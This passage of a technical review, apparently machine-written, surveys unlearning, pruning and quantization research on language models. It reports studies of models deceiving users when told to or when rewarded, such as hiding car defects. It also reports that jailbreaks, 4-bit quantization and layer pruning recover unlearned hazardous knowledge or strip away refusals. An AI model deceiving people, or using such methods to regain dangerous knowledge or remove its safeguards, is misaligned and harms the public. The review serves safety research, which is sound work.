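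Coding is a broad skill, and almost every line of code looks different from prose. A recipe for a pathogen, however, uses the same vocabulary and grammar as a harmless biology paper, so the neurons active on one are likely to be active on the other. Python was difficult to separate from other code, which suggests that closely related material is harder to remove selectively. Even for code, Pochinkov and Schoots don't know whether they removed knowledge of programming or just the ability to handle text laid out as code. They also did not test whether fine-tuning would quickly restore the skill.

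### Unlearning on WMDP

WMDP, the set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, provides a test with narrower targets. Li and colleagues, who created it, also developed an unlearning method, CUT, that does not score weights or neurons. They first compute the model's activations for a prompt that calls it a novice at a hazardous subject and subtract those for a prompt that calls it an expert. The difference, $h$, represents a lack of expertise. They then train the model to minimise

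$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\lVert M(x)-(M_0(x)+c\,h)\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\lVert M(x)-M_0(x)\rVert^2$$

where $M$ and $M_0$ are the activations of the new and original models at one layer. The first term moves activations on hazardous texts in the novice direction, and the second keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. Training changes only that layer and the two before it. A revised version called RMU, now a standard baseline, replaces $h$ with a random vector.

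In Zephyr-7B, CUT lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% and on the cybersecurity questions from 42.9% to 24.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, the general exam, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Li and colleagues also tried selective synaptic dampening, which uses Fisher information to find weights that matter much more for the forget set than for other data, and shrinks them. It left biology accuracy at 55.2% and lowered MMLU accuracy to 41.5%, so on this test it did much worse than CUT, which doesn't use a weight-importance score.

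CUT lowered Zephyr's average MMLU score only slightly and preserved most of its performance in college biology and computer science. But it greatly reduced Zephyr's scores on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the hazardous material. It apparently removed a whole area of knowledge, including parts that a medical student or a system administrator would need.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the published questions are a good proxy for more dangerous ones. They had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on these was similar to accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

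### Choosing what to edit

In *WAGLE*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024) first tested whether standard Wanda scores could guide unlearning. They trained a model to forget facts about invented people, but updated only the weights that Wanda would have kept. Forgetting became much weaker as they updated fewer weights. Standard Wanda scores reflect a weight's importance for general text, so they don't identify which weights matter for the facts to be forgotten.

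Their own method scores a weight by how much the forget loss changes when that weight is rescaled and the rest of the model readjusts to preserve utility:

$$\ell_{\text{forget}}(\epsilon\odot\theta^*(\epsilon))-\ell_{\text{forget}}(\theta^*(1)),\qquad \theta^*(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\,\ell_{\text{retain}}(\epsilon\odot\theta)$$

Here $\epsilon$ holds one multiplier for each weight, and $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication. Jia and colleagues estimate the change from gradients, because retraining the model for each weight would be impossible. Optimal Brain Surgeon also lets other weights compensate for a deletion, but it has a single loss, while this method has one loss for what the model should forget and another for what it should keep. Jia and colleagues report that updating only the high-scoring weights improved several unlearning methods, including on WMDP.

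*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong et al., 2026) scores feed-forward neurons instead. Its method, HGU, samples the model's answers to questions and finds statements that trusted sources do not support. For each neuron, it sums $|a\,g|$ over the words in those statements, where $a$ is the neuron's activation and $g$ is the gradient of the word's log-probability with respect to $a$. This score is SNIP's with activations in place of weights, plus some additional weighting. For each neuron in the top 1% of every layer, HGU then trains a factor that reduces the neuron's activation, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

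The table shows Zephyr-7B's average accuracy on the three WMDP subjects and on MMLU. GA (gradient ascent) raises the loss on the forget set. NPO (negative preference optimization) treats the forget set as examples of bad answers. As used here, both methods also penalise changes to the model's predictions on the retain set.

| Method | What it edits | Hazardous questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
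| None | – | 52.6% | 58.6% |
| GA | not selected by score | 33.5% | 54.2% |
| NPO | not selected by score | 31.2% | 55.0% |
| RMU | a few layers | 28.6% | 56.1% |
| LLM-Eraser | parts chosen by selective pruning | 25.8% | 57.0% |
| HGU, random choice | random neurons | 30.1% | 56.9% |
| HGU, activation size only | most active neurons | 27.4% | 57.0% |
| HGU | neurons with the highest scores | 24.4% | 57.7% |

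LLM-Eraser and HGU, the methods that choose what to edit, have the best results on both measures. But HGU with randomly chosen neurons achieves 22.5 points of the full method's 28.2-point reduction in accuracy on hazardous questions. Most of HGU's effect therefore comes from training the dimmers, and choosing neurons by score adds less. Differences between the best methods mean little once accuracy is close to guessing.

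Zhang, Zhong and colleagues restored the chosen neurons' original activations in the edited model to try to show that those neurons cause the effect. This brought back 62.8% of the removed behaviour, compared with 8.7% when they restored the same number of other neurons in the same layers. However, HGU had weakened only the chosen neurons, so restoring them largely reverses the edit. The experiment confirms that the edit works through those neurons, but the knowledge could still be stored elsewhere. The choice of neurons also varied with the random seed, and sets chosen with different seeds shared about 60% of their neurons (an IoU of 0.43).

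It is also unclear why the method should remove hazardous knowledge in particular. HGU is meant to find the neurons that produce unsupported statements, while WMDP measures correct answers. In a related test that used physics, law and economics as stand-ins for hazardous subjects, accuracy fell to about 15%. A model that had only lost the knowledge would score about 25% by guessing, so the lower score suggests that the model either avoids the right answers, which requires some knowledge of them, or often chooses none of the options.

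### Multiple-choice scores and written answers

An unlearned model may also fail multiple-choice questions because it can no longer write properly. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and also asked WMDP questions that required written answers. Fan, Wang and colleagues used another model to judge whether each response implied the correct answer. About 70% of the original model's responses did, compared with 16% after RMU and 2% after NPO.

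NPO looks almost perfect by this measure, but it badly damaged the model. In one example, the model replied to a biology question by repeating a meaningless fragment of text. NPO lowered the scores of all four answer options, so the model's wrong choice did not reflect a specific loss of knowledge. MMLU accuracy was 46% with NPO and 60% with RMU, although their WMDP accuracy was nearly the same (28% and 27%). RMU preserved more of the model's ability to write, but some hazardous knowledge was still accessible.

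### Quantization can restore forgotten text

Even when an unlearned model passes these tests, its weights may still contain the knowledge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that rounding the weights to 4 bits could restore it. Quantization can also weaken refusals.

The experiments used MUSE, a benchmark that first fine-tunes a model on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels to provide known text to unlearn. They tested GA and NPO, each with one of two constraints to preserve utility. The gradient-descent constraint continues training on the retain set, and the KL constraint keeps predictions on that set close to the original model's. Models unlearned with these constraints kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

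The table gives the results for the novels. The reproduction score measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the book, and utility measures how well it answers questions about related material it was supposed to keep.

| Model | Reproduction, full precision → 4-bit | Utility, full precision → 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 → 85.3 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 → 13.6 | 74.5 → 62.0 |
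| GA, gradient-descent constraint | 0.0 → 17.9 | 44.2 → 51.9 |
| GA, KL constraint | 13.0 → 75.6 | 33.7 → 51.3 |
| NPO, gradient-descent constraint | 0.4 → 66.0 | 58.6 → 53.2 |
| NPO, KL constraint | 12.4 → 70.9 | 35.1 → 50.4 |

With three of the four methods, quantization restored most of the ability to reproduce the books. Utility also moved to about 50, close to the quantized original's score, as we would expect if quantization had largely reversed the unlearning. The published percentages are somewhat higher than these scores because each quantized model is apparently compared with the quantized original. For example, GA with the KL constraint scored 75.6, which is 89% of the quantized original's 85.3.

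GPTQ and AWQ, which use calibration data to reduce rounding errors, gave almost the same results on the news articles as simple rounding. Quantizing to 8 bits changed little. Nobody had to retrain the model or show it the forgotten text to recover the information, so it must still have been in the weights. Łucki and colleagues (2024) traced the effects of unlearning to a small number of weights, which also suggests that the knowledge was hidden rather than deleted.

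### Edits smaller than a rounding step

Zhang and colleagues explain the recovery by the small size of the changes that unlearning makes. Developers use low learning rates and utility constraints to avoid damaging the model, so each weight moves very little. If quantization with $N$ bits rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$, then

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

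Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8. The rounding step is 0.8/8 = 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.8/128 = 0.00625 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.237 to 0.230, both values round to 0.2 at 4 bits, so the edit to that weight disappears. At 8 bits they round to 0.2375 and 0.23125, which preserves most of the difference.

A change smaller than the step size can survive if it carries a weight across the boundary between two permitted values, although the paper states that a change must exceed the step size. If the weights were spread evenly between those values, a shift of 0.007 would move about 7% of them across a boundary, each by a full 0.1. The average shift would still be 0.007, but it would come from a few large jumps instead of many small adjustments.

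The size of the changes therefore can't be the whole explanation. The original model had learned the novels by fine-tuning at the same low learning rate later used for unlearning, yet much of that knowledge survived 4-bit rounding. Forgetting seems to be more sensitive to noise than learning was. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) supports this idea, attributing the failure to sharp directions in the forget loss, along which a small disturbance to the weights is enough to undo the forgetting.

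### Hazardous knowledge after quantization

Zhang and colleagues didn't test WMDP, and the effect may be weaker there. When Fan and colleagues quantized their unlearned models to 4 bits, WMDP accuracy stayed at 28% with NPO and fell from 27% to 26% with RMU. On the Harry Potter data, the NPO model's score on questions about the books rose from 2.1 to 30.3, so their procedure could detect recovery. But after quantization they tested WMDP only with multiple-choice questions, so they might have missed knowledge that would show up in written answers.

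Results for RMU conflict even on the same novels. In Zhang and colleagues' test, RMU had reduced the model's utility to zero. Quantization brought utility back to 41.8 and raised the reproduction score from 14.2 to 50.5. In Fan and colleagues' test, RMU had left utility at 59.6. Quantization cut it to 25.8 and lowered the score on questions about the books from 24.4 to 8.2. The effect of quantization evidently depends on how researchers tune the unlearning method, as well as on which method they use.

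### Making unlearning survive quantization

Zhang and colleagues propose using a higher learning rate, so that the edits are large enough to survive, and limiting the damage by updating only part of the model. Their method, SURE, scores each module, such as an attention head or feed-forward block, by the size of the forget loss's gradient with respect to its weights:

$$s_i=\lVert\nabla_{\theta_i}L_{\text{forget}}\rVert$$

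The method then trains only the highest-scoring modules, between 1% and 10% of the total. After 4-bit quantization, the reproduction score for GA with the KL constraint was 16.4 instead of 75.6, but utility was 35.5 instead of 51.3. The side effect was worse for GA with the gradient-descent constraint, whose score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2 even before quantization.

Updating every module at the high learning rate usually did much more damage, reducing utility almost to zero with three of the four methods. This shows that restricting the update helps, but not that choosing modules by gradient does, because Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their choice with a random one. In the HGU experiments, randomly chosen neurons gave most of the benefit.

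Later methods try other ways to preserve the edit:

- *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) concentrates the changes in a LoRA addition so that they are large enough to survive rounding. On the novels, this raised the 4-bit utility of one version of NPO from 50.2 to 58.1.
- *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a reproduction score of 0.9 on the novels after 4-bit quantization. SimNPO, a simpler form of NPO, went from 0 to 71.3 in the same comparison.
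- *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* uses gradients to choose which layers to update and curvature to guide the quantization.

These three studies report their quantization results on MUSE, so they provide no direct evidence about hazardous knowledge. HGU was tested on WMDP, where quantizing the edited model to 4 bits raised its accuracy on hazardous questions from 24.4% to 26.8% and lowered its MMLU score from 57.7% to 56.6%. But in other tests, jailbreaks recovered 38.4% of the content HGU was meant to suppress.

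Another approach changes the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone, so there is no weight edit that rounding could erase. GUARD-IT, the method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, and its MMLU accuracy only from 58.9% to 58.1%. This approach may suit a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it offers little protection for a downloadable model, because the weights still contain the knowledge and a user can run them without the intervention.

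## Honesty in pruned models

Unlearning studies test whether a model still contains a piece of information. Honesty also depends on whether the model's statements match that information, and some researchers try to check this with lie detectors that read the model's activations while it processes a sentence. In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether these detectors still work after pruning.

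### Probes for true and false statements

Fu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short statements such as "The moon orbits around the Earth." They recorded the residual stream at the last token in layer 12, counting from 0, and trained a small classifier to tell true statements from false ones. If $a$ is the list of activations, a logistic regression probe estimates

$$P(\text{true})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u\cdot a+b)}}$$

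where training sets the coefficients $u$ and the constant $b$. The statements covered six topics, including the locations of cities, chemical symbols and Spanish vocabulary, each in an affirmative and a negated version. The researchers trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it had to find a signal of truth that different subjects share.

Wanda pruning at 50% sparsity lowered the probe's average accuracy from 90.1% to 77.8%. On statements about cities it fell from 98.9% to 89.7%, and on negated ones ("The city of Bhopal is not in India") from 99.4% to 72.2%. Accuracy on general scientific facts fell from 90.3% to 74.5%. Fu and colleagues trained new probes on the pruned model's activations, so the drop doesn't come from an outdated probe. The pruned model may still distinguish true from false within each topic, but in ways that differ more between topics. Training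 and testing a probe on the same topic would check this.

To compare layers, the researchers measured how far apart true and false statements lie in each of the $d$ dimensions of the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{sep}_l=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\text{variance between the two classes in dimension } j}{\text{variance within the classes in dimension } j}$$

Separation was strongest around layers 10 to 15 at every level of sparsity. It declined as sparsity rose, with similar curves from 20% to 50% and a much lower one at 65%. Probes showed damage at lower sparsity. Their accuracy on negated statements about cities was already down to 73.3% at 40% sparsity and fell to 63.2% at 65%. The separation measure treats each dimension separately, while a probe combines them, so the measure only roughly indicates what a probe can detect.

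### Why sparing the middle layers failed

Wanda normally removes the same share of weights from every layer. Fu and colleagues reasoned that the layers with the clearest separation should keep more of their weights. Their first method, SWL, scales the separations to add up to 1, then sets each layer's sparsity in proportion to $1-\mathrm{sep}_l$, within a narrow range around the overall target of 50%. The middle layers therefore kept more weights than the early and late layers.

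The probes became slightly worse. The loss for logistic regression, 0.3 percentage points, is well within the margin of error, but with standard web text as calibration data, SWL did worse than uniform pruning in all 12 combinations of three models and four kinds of probe.

Fu and colleagues conclude that SWL removed important weights from the layers it pruned more heavily. The activations at layer 12 depend only on the layers up to that point, so pruning later layers cannot affect the probe, and the damage must have come from the early layers. A signal can be easiest to read in the middle of the network because earlier layers have already computed it, so good probe accuracy at a layer is a poor reason to protect that layer by pruning the ones before it more heavily.

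### Combining separation with outliers

The repair borrows from an existing method called OWL, which prunes less in layers with more outliers. OWL counts a weight as an outlier if its Wanda score is more than a set multiple (here five) of the layer's average. In a layer with an average score of 0.2, any weight with a score above 1.0 is an outlier.

Fu and colleagues' final method, TPLO, starts with SWL's sparsity for each layer but uses OWL's for the first ten. It then shifts every layer's sparsity by the same amount to bring the average back to 50%. The table gives average accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with web text as calibration data. The mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. CCS needs no labels and looks for a direction that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. TTPD separates truth from whether a sentence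 is affirmative or negated.

| Pruning at 50% | Logistic regression | Mass-mean | CCS | TTPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 90.2% | 82.2% | 93.2% |
| Wanda, uniform | 77.8% | 74.9% | 55.2% | 85.6% |
| SWL | 77.5% | 74.2% | 54.9% | 84.4% |
| OWL | 79.9% | 78.0% | 57.3% | 87.8% |
| TPLO | 80.8% | 79.3% | 60.2% | 87.9% |

The paper's headline figure of 88% comes from TTPD, the most robust probe. The best result, 88.7%, also required adding text based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, to the calibration data. This recovers 3.1 of the 7.6 points lost to uniform pruning. OWL alone achieves most of the gain without using any information about truth. In Llama 2 13B, TPLO with web text scored 87.2% on TTPD, below both OWL (88.4%) and uniform Wanda (87.6%).

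TPLO also keeps SWL's heavier pruning of the last layers, where the probe cannot detect the damage, so part of its advantage may come from moving damage there. The model was no worse at predicting ordinary text than with uniform Wanda. Perplexity was 11.91 with TPLO and 11.97 with uniform Wanda, compared with 8.28 for the intact model.

### Correct answers, readable truth and honesty

Fu and colleagues use "lie detection" and "hallucination detection" interchangeably, for finding fluent responses that are untrue. This merges three properties that can come apart:

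- A model gives correct answers if its statements match the facts.
- It has a readable signal of truth if a probe can tell true from false statements by its activations.
- It is honest, in Ren and colleagues' sense, if its statements match its own beliefs.

A model that has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia is dishonest if it names Sydney to please a user. Its activations may still distinguish the true answer from the false one. A more accurate model can be less honest. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 64.4% for accuracy and 56.2% for honesty under pressure, while Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct scored 50.1% and 60.1%.

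Fu and colleagues applied their probes to statements from a dataset rather than to the model's own replies, so the main experiment contains no lies by the model. It does not show whether pruned models deceive more often, or whether a probe trained on supplied statements would detect the deception if they did.

The probes may also have become less accurate partly because pruning removed factual knowledge from the model. Uniform Wanda lowered the model's score on a test of common-sense questions from 76.2% to 65.4%, and the share of its written TruthfulQA answers that a judging model rated truthful fell from 60.1% to 55.1%. If pruning removed the information about where Bhopal is, the model has no belief about the city's location for a probe to detect. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking the pruned model whether each statement is true and testing the probes only on statements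 the model still classifies correctly.

### Truthfulness after quantization

Quantization to 4 bits seems to do less damage. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could label statements as true or false. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 97.2% of simple affirmative statements correctly at full precision and 95.1% or 96.8% at 4 bits, depending on the method. Two 2-bit versions scored 85.1% and 68.5%, and the weaker one did no better than guessing on negated statements. There were exceptions at 4 bits, such as one method that cut Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on statements joined by "and" from 91.8% to 73.7%.

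Fu and colleagues also told the models to act as dishonest assistants that always lie. The models often reversed their answers, but probes in the upper layers could still tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly. This shows that instructions can make a model's answers contradict its internal signal of what is true. The same happened at full precision, so the result isn't evidence that quantization makes models more deceptive. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test lies of omission or strategic deception in longer conversations.

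*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) likewise found a strong signal in three 4-bit models. The best linear probes had AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000, where AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one. The study has no full-precision baseline, so it can't show how much quantization weakened the signal. Its probes also read hidden states from answers that were supplied to the models.

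### Neurons behind true and false answers

Other researchers score neurons for truthfulness and then switch them off. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, use integrated gradients. For a neuron with activation $n$ on the real input and $n'$ on a baseline input, the score for an answer with probability $f$ is

$$(n-n')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(n'+\alpha(n-n')\big)}{\partial n}\,d\alpha$$

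Like SNIP, this score multiplies a size by a gradient, but it averages the gradient over the path from $n'$ to $n$. It can therefore detect a neuron that SNIP would miss because the gradient is near zero at the end of the path. The researchers subtract the score for the wrong answer from the score for the right one and keep neurons for which the difference is consistently positive.

Switching off 37 such neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its accuracy on two-choice TruthfulQA questions from 62.2% to 43.3%, while switching off 37 random neurons left it at 62.1%. The effect varied greatly between models. In OLMo-2 7B, switching off 655 neurons changed accuracy by only 1.4 points. Accuracy also fell on TriviaQA and MMLU. The researchers take this as evidence of a general truth mechanism, but damage to the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions could also explain the lower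 scores, and none of these tests measures whether the model's statements match its beliefs.

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for neurons that predict false answers. The researchers trained a probe with a penalty that pushes most of its coefficients to zero, which left fewer than 0.1% of the neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, these predicted errors on trivia questions with 70.1% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for the same number of random neurons. Amplifying these neurons' activations generally made models more likely to accept false premises, give in to a user's objections and follow harmful instructions. The paper concludes that the neurons encode a tendency to comply, not factual errors as such.

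*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) reports a re-test that gives more support to the claim that the selected neurons predict false answers than to the claim that false answers originate in them. Suppressing nine selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. If the selected neurons caused false answers, suppressing them should have raised accuracy. Of the 22 neurons selected in three experiments, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the selection. The penalty used in selection picks one neuron from such a correlated group almost arbitrarily, so a different sample of questions can produce a different set.

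### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adopt a user's views even when those views are wrong. Most studies locate it with probes and then change the model without deleting any parts. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found the signal in a few middle-layer heads and steered their activations, and *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) selected about 3% of neurons and fine-tuned only those. Among the studies that used ablation, *Perturbation Probing* switched off 20 neurons in Qwen3.5-2B. Before the ablation, the model abandoned its answer on 11 of 30 factual questions when challenged, and afterwards it abandoned none. In a 4B model, 16.7% of answers still changed after 50 neurons were ablated. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) ablated heads one at a time and found that the most important ones could substitute for one another.

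In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) used a pruning score called B-TAP, the signed SNIP method from the research on harmful answers. They applied it to 512 examples in which a model gave up a correct answer after a user suggested a wrong one or expressed doubt. They protected weights that matter for neutral questions and everyday instructions, and deleted 1,000 others. On new questions, the share of answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed under such pressure fell from 57.4% to 37.5%, while its general abilities hardly changed. Deleting random weights of similar size left the share at 57.4%.

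The pruned model also became less responsive to good corrections. When a source described as reliable gave the right answer to a question the model had got wrong, the log-odds of that answer rose by 2.86, compared with 6.14 before pruning. Sycophancy and learning from reliable sources apparently depend on some of the same weights. When the researchers selected weights using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinions, 38.8% of those selected in Llama had also been selected for sycophancy. For comparison, the overlap was 84.7% when the sycophancy selection was repeated with new examples, and only 1.0% for weights selected using trivia questions.

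Sycophancy isn't necessarily dishonest. If a user's false claim changes what the model believes, the model is mistaken when it repeats the claim, but it isn't lying. When Shapira and colleagues told four frontier models that only a private grader would see their answers, the user's claim influenced those answers about as much as when the user would see them. That result fits a change in belief better than an attempt to please the user. Pruning had no consistent effect on excessive praise of a user's work or validation of their moral views, so a score for one kind of sycophancy doesn't necessarily identify the parts of the model responsible for other kinds.

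### Deception

No published study appears to have computed a pruning score on a model's deceptive answers and deleted the weights it selected. The closest work is two studies of attention heads. In one, *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie about facts it knew. They chose heads by zeroing them and measuring the effect directly, instead of estimating it from gradients. Zeroing 12 of the 1,024 heads reduced false answers to the rate of the model's honest mistakes. Because the model was told to lie, these heads may carry the instruction to answer falsely, and a model that lies without being told to might not use them.

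Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, studied models that deceive without being told to. They placed four reasoning models in situations that reward deception, such as selling a used car with hidden defects or bluffing at cards. To find sentences that raised the rate of deceptive outcomes by more than 30 percentage points, they cut off each stretch of reasoning at about 15 different sentences, concentrating on the parts where the rate changed most, and sampled 50 continuations from each cut. They then selected fewer than 10% of the attention heads using attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation. Replacing those heads' activations at these sentences made deception less likely, even in situations not used to select the heads.

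This is the closest thing to an importance score for deception itself, but it selects activations to replace, not weights to delete. The labels also vary in quality. A false claim about one's cards is clearly deceptive, but in a maze game, any advice that isn't on a shortest path is labelled deceptive, even if it was an honest mistake.

To apply B-TAP to deception, researchers would need statements in which the model contradicts a belief they had already recorded, and honest answers on the same subjects to identify the weights to protect. After deleting the selected weights, they would need to record the model's beliefs again, because the deletion may have removed a belief rather than the tendency to contradict it.

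## How compression changes refusal in deployed models

People who compress a model usually don't intend to change which requests it refuses. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested how compression affects two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They compared each original, stored at 16 bits per weight, with an 8-bit version and two 4-bit versions. One 4-bit version used AWQ, which scales the weights that matter most to a layer's output so that rounding affects them less. The other rounded the weights in groups without this scaling.

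### Deceptive and unsafe requests at 4 bits

The larger model has 4 billion weights. Each benchmark used 300 prompts, and another language model judged the answers.

| Version | Deceptive requests fulfilled | Unsafe requests fulfilled | Ordinary requests answered well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 42.67% | 14.67% | 66.00% |
| 8-bit | 47.00% | 13.33% | 62.67% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 45.33% | 11.00% | 62.33% |
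| 4-bit, simple rounding | 53.67% | 19.00% | 57.67% |

Agnihotri and colleagues report no confidence intervals. If two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ come from independent samples of $n$ prompts, the 95% margin of error on their difference is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With simple rounding, compliance with deceptive requests rose by 11 points, with a margin of error of 8 points. That rise is unlikely to be chance, although it is the largest of a dozen comparisons and would not be statistically significant under the strictest correction for that many. Unsafe answers rose by 4.33 points, which could easily be noise because the margin of error is 6 points. A study would need about 1,170 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size.

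The 4-bit version fulfilled 13 more unsafe requests than the original. If both versions answered the same 300 prompts, a paired analysis could be more sensitive. It would find the difference significant if no more than 37 answers in total had changed category, counting changes in both directions, but the paper reports only each version's totals, not how many answers changed.

A separate run provides better evidence that refusals weakened. It used 426 unsafe requests from the same benchmark and a different judging model. The fulfilment rate rose from 35.92% to 44.13%, an increase of 8.21 points, which exceeds the margin of 6.6 points. The original model's rate was more than twice as high as in the first run, and Agnihotri and colleagues attribute this to the change of judge.

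They suggest that deceptive requests are more sensitive to quantization because these requests are subtler and sometimes morally grey. A simpler possible explanation is that more of the deceptive requests were close to the boundary between refusal and compliance, where a small change in the weights can alter the answer. This is probably the case, since the original model fulfilled 43% of the deceptive requests but only 15% of the unsafe ones. AWQ, which also stores 4 bits per weight, changed neither rate by more than the margin of error.

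### Broken text counted as compliance

In the smaller model, with 1.7 billion weights, simple rounding raised the share of unsafe requests fulfilled from 56.67% to 77.56% over 450 prompts, but it also raised the share of incoherent answers from 3.11% to 42%. Agnihotri and colleagues counted an answer as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. For example, when a user asked for an insult, the model produced a loop of sentences about insinuations.

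By these figures, the share of answers that were both coherent and harmful rose by at most 4.4 points, and it may have fallen. The compressed model gave incoherent answers 42% of the time, so at most 58% of its answers were both coherent and compliant. The original model's share was at least 53.56%, since it fulfilled 56.67% of requests and 3.11% of its answers were incoherent. The repetition check is crude, because a repetitive answer can still contain harmful advice, but most of the 21-point rise probably reflects damage to the model's writing.

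Multiple-choice tests hardly showed this damage, because a model that can no longer write a paragraph can still choose between fixed answers. The 1.7B model's score on TruthfulQA rose from 45.89% to 48.84%, while the share of programming problems it solved fell from 41.46% to 9.15%.

### Removing whole layers

Pruning can reduce refusals much more. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, deleted whole layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. They scored each layer by how much it changes the residual stream,

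$$\mathrm{BI}_\ell=1-\cos(h_{\ell-1},h_\ell)$$

and removed the lowest-scoring ones, between an eighth and a quarter of the layers. A layer that leaves the direction of the residual stream almost unchanged scores near zero. The score does not measure whether that small change matters for a particular behaviour.

The original models refused 66% to 97% of 100 unsafe prompts, and the pruned models refused 29% to 51%. A sixth of the calibration examples came from a set that mixed harmful and harmless requests, so including some safety data was not enough to protect refusals. Pruning also left every model with at most 7% of its original score on mathematics and on calling software functions.

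The judge searched the first 300 characters of each response for 27 refusal phrases. Its labels matched a human rater's on 92% of 240 responses, so it was fairly good at recognising refusals. But Dhoka and colleagues did not check whether the responses it didn't label as refusals gave harmful help, and models this badly damaged may often have produced useless responses.

The combined safety score makes the damage look milder. It averages the refusal rate on unsafe prompts and the answer rate on harmless ones, so a model that never refuses anything scores 0.5. The pruned Llama model kept 75% of its original score, but only 39% of its original margin above 0.5.

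### What retraining restored

Dhoka and colleagues then retrained the pruned models on answers written by the unpruned ones. The training text came in equal parts from six sets, one of which contained harmful requests. After a million tokens, the combined safety score had returned to 96% to 104% of its original value in all four models, while the mathematics score had recovered to only 15% to 38%.

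How often a model refuses prompts after retraining depends on the data used. The original Qwen2.5 model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless prompts worded to look suspicious. After retraining on the equal mixture, the model was still overcautious, refusing 59% of the harmless prompts. An optimiser used short trial runs to choose another mixture, which contained no safety data. After retraining on that mixture, the model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of the harmless ones.

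The combined score is almost the same for the original model, (97 + 49)/2 = 73, and this last one, (50 + 94)/2 = 72. The measure $d'$, which captures how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones regardless of its general caution, is about 1.9 for the original and 1.6 for the retrained model, so most of the change was a loss of caution. A developer who looked only at the combined score would conclude that safety had fully recovered, although the retrained model answered half of the unsafe prompts.

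### Pruning and quantization compared

A judge that detects incoherent text can distinguish a loss of refusals from a loss of language ability. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used such a judge to test LLaVA-v1.6-13B, which takes images and text as input. Their 420 harmful inputs include harmful text with an ordinary picture, harmful pictures with a neutral question, and harmful instructions written inside an image.

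| Version | Coherent refusal | Incoherent | Coherent harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| Wanda, 10% sparsity | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% |
| Wanda, 20% sparsity | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% |
| Wanda, 30% sparsity | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| Wanda, 50% sparsity | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |
| 4-bit quantization | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |

Refusals declined gradually up to 30% sparsity, and the model broke down somewhere between 30% and 50%. At 50%, it gave fewer coherent harmful answers than the original model. If every response except a refusal had counted as a successful attack, the measured attack success rate would have risen from 61% to 78%.

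Quantization preserved more refusals than pruning at 50% sparsity and saved more memory (about three quarters, compared with at most half). Its advantage in refusals over pruning at 30% sparsity was only 2.2 points, well within the margin of error. Refusals fell 5 points from the original model to the 4-bit version, slightly less than the 6.5-point margin of error if the samples are treated as independent.

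### Flagged components and random ones

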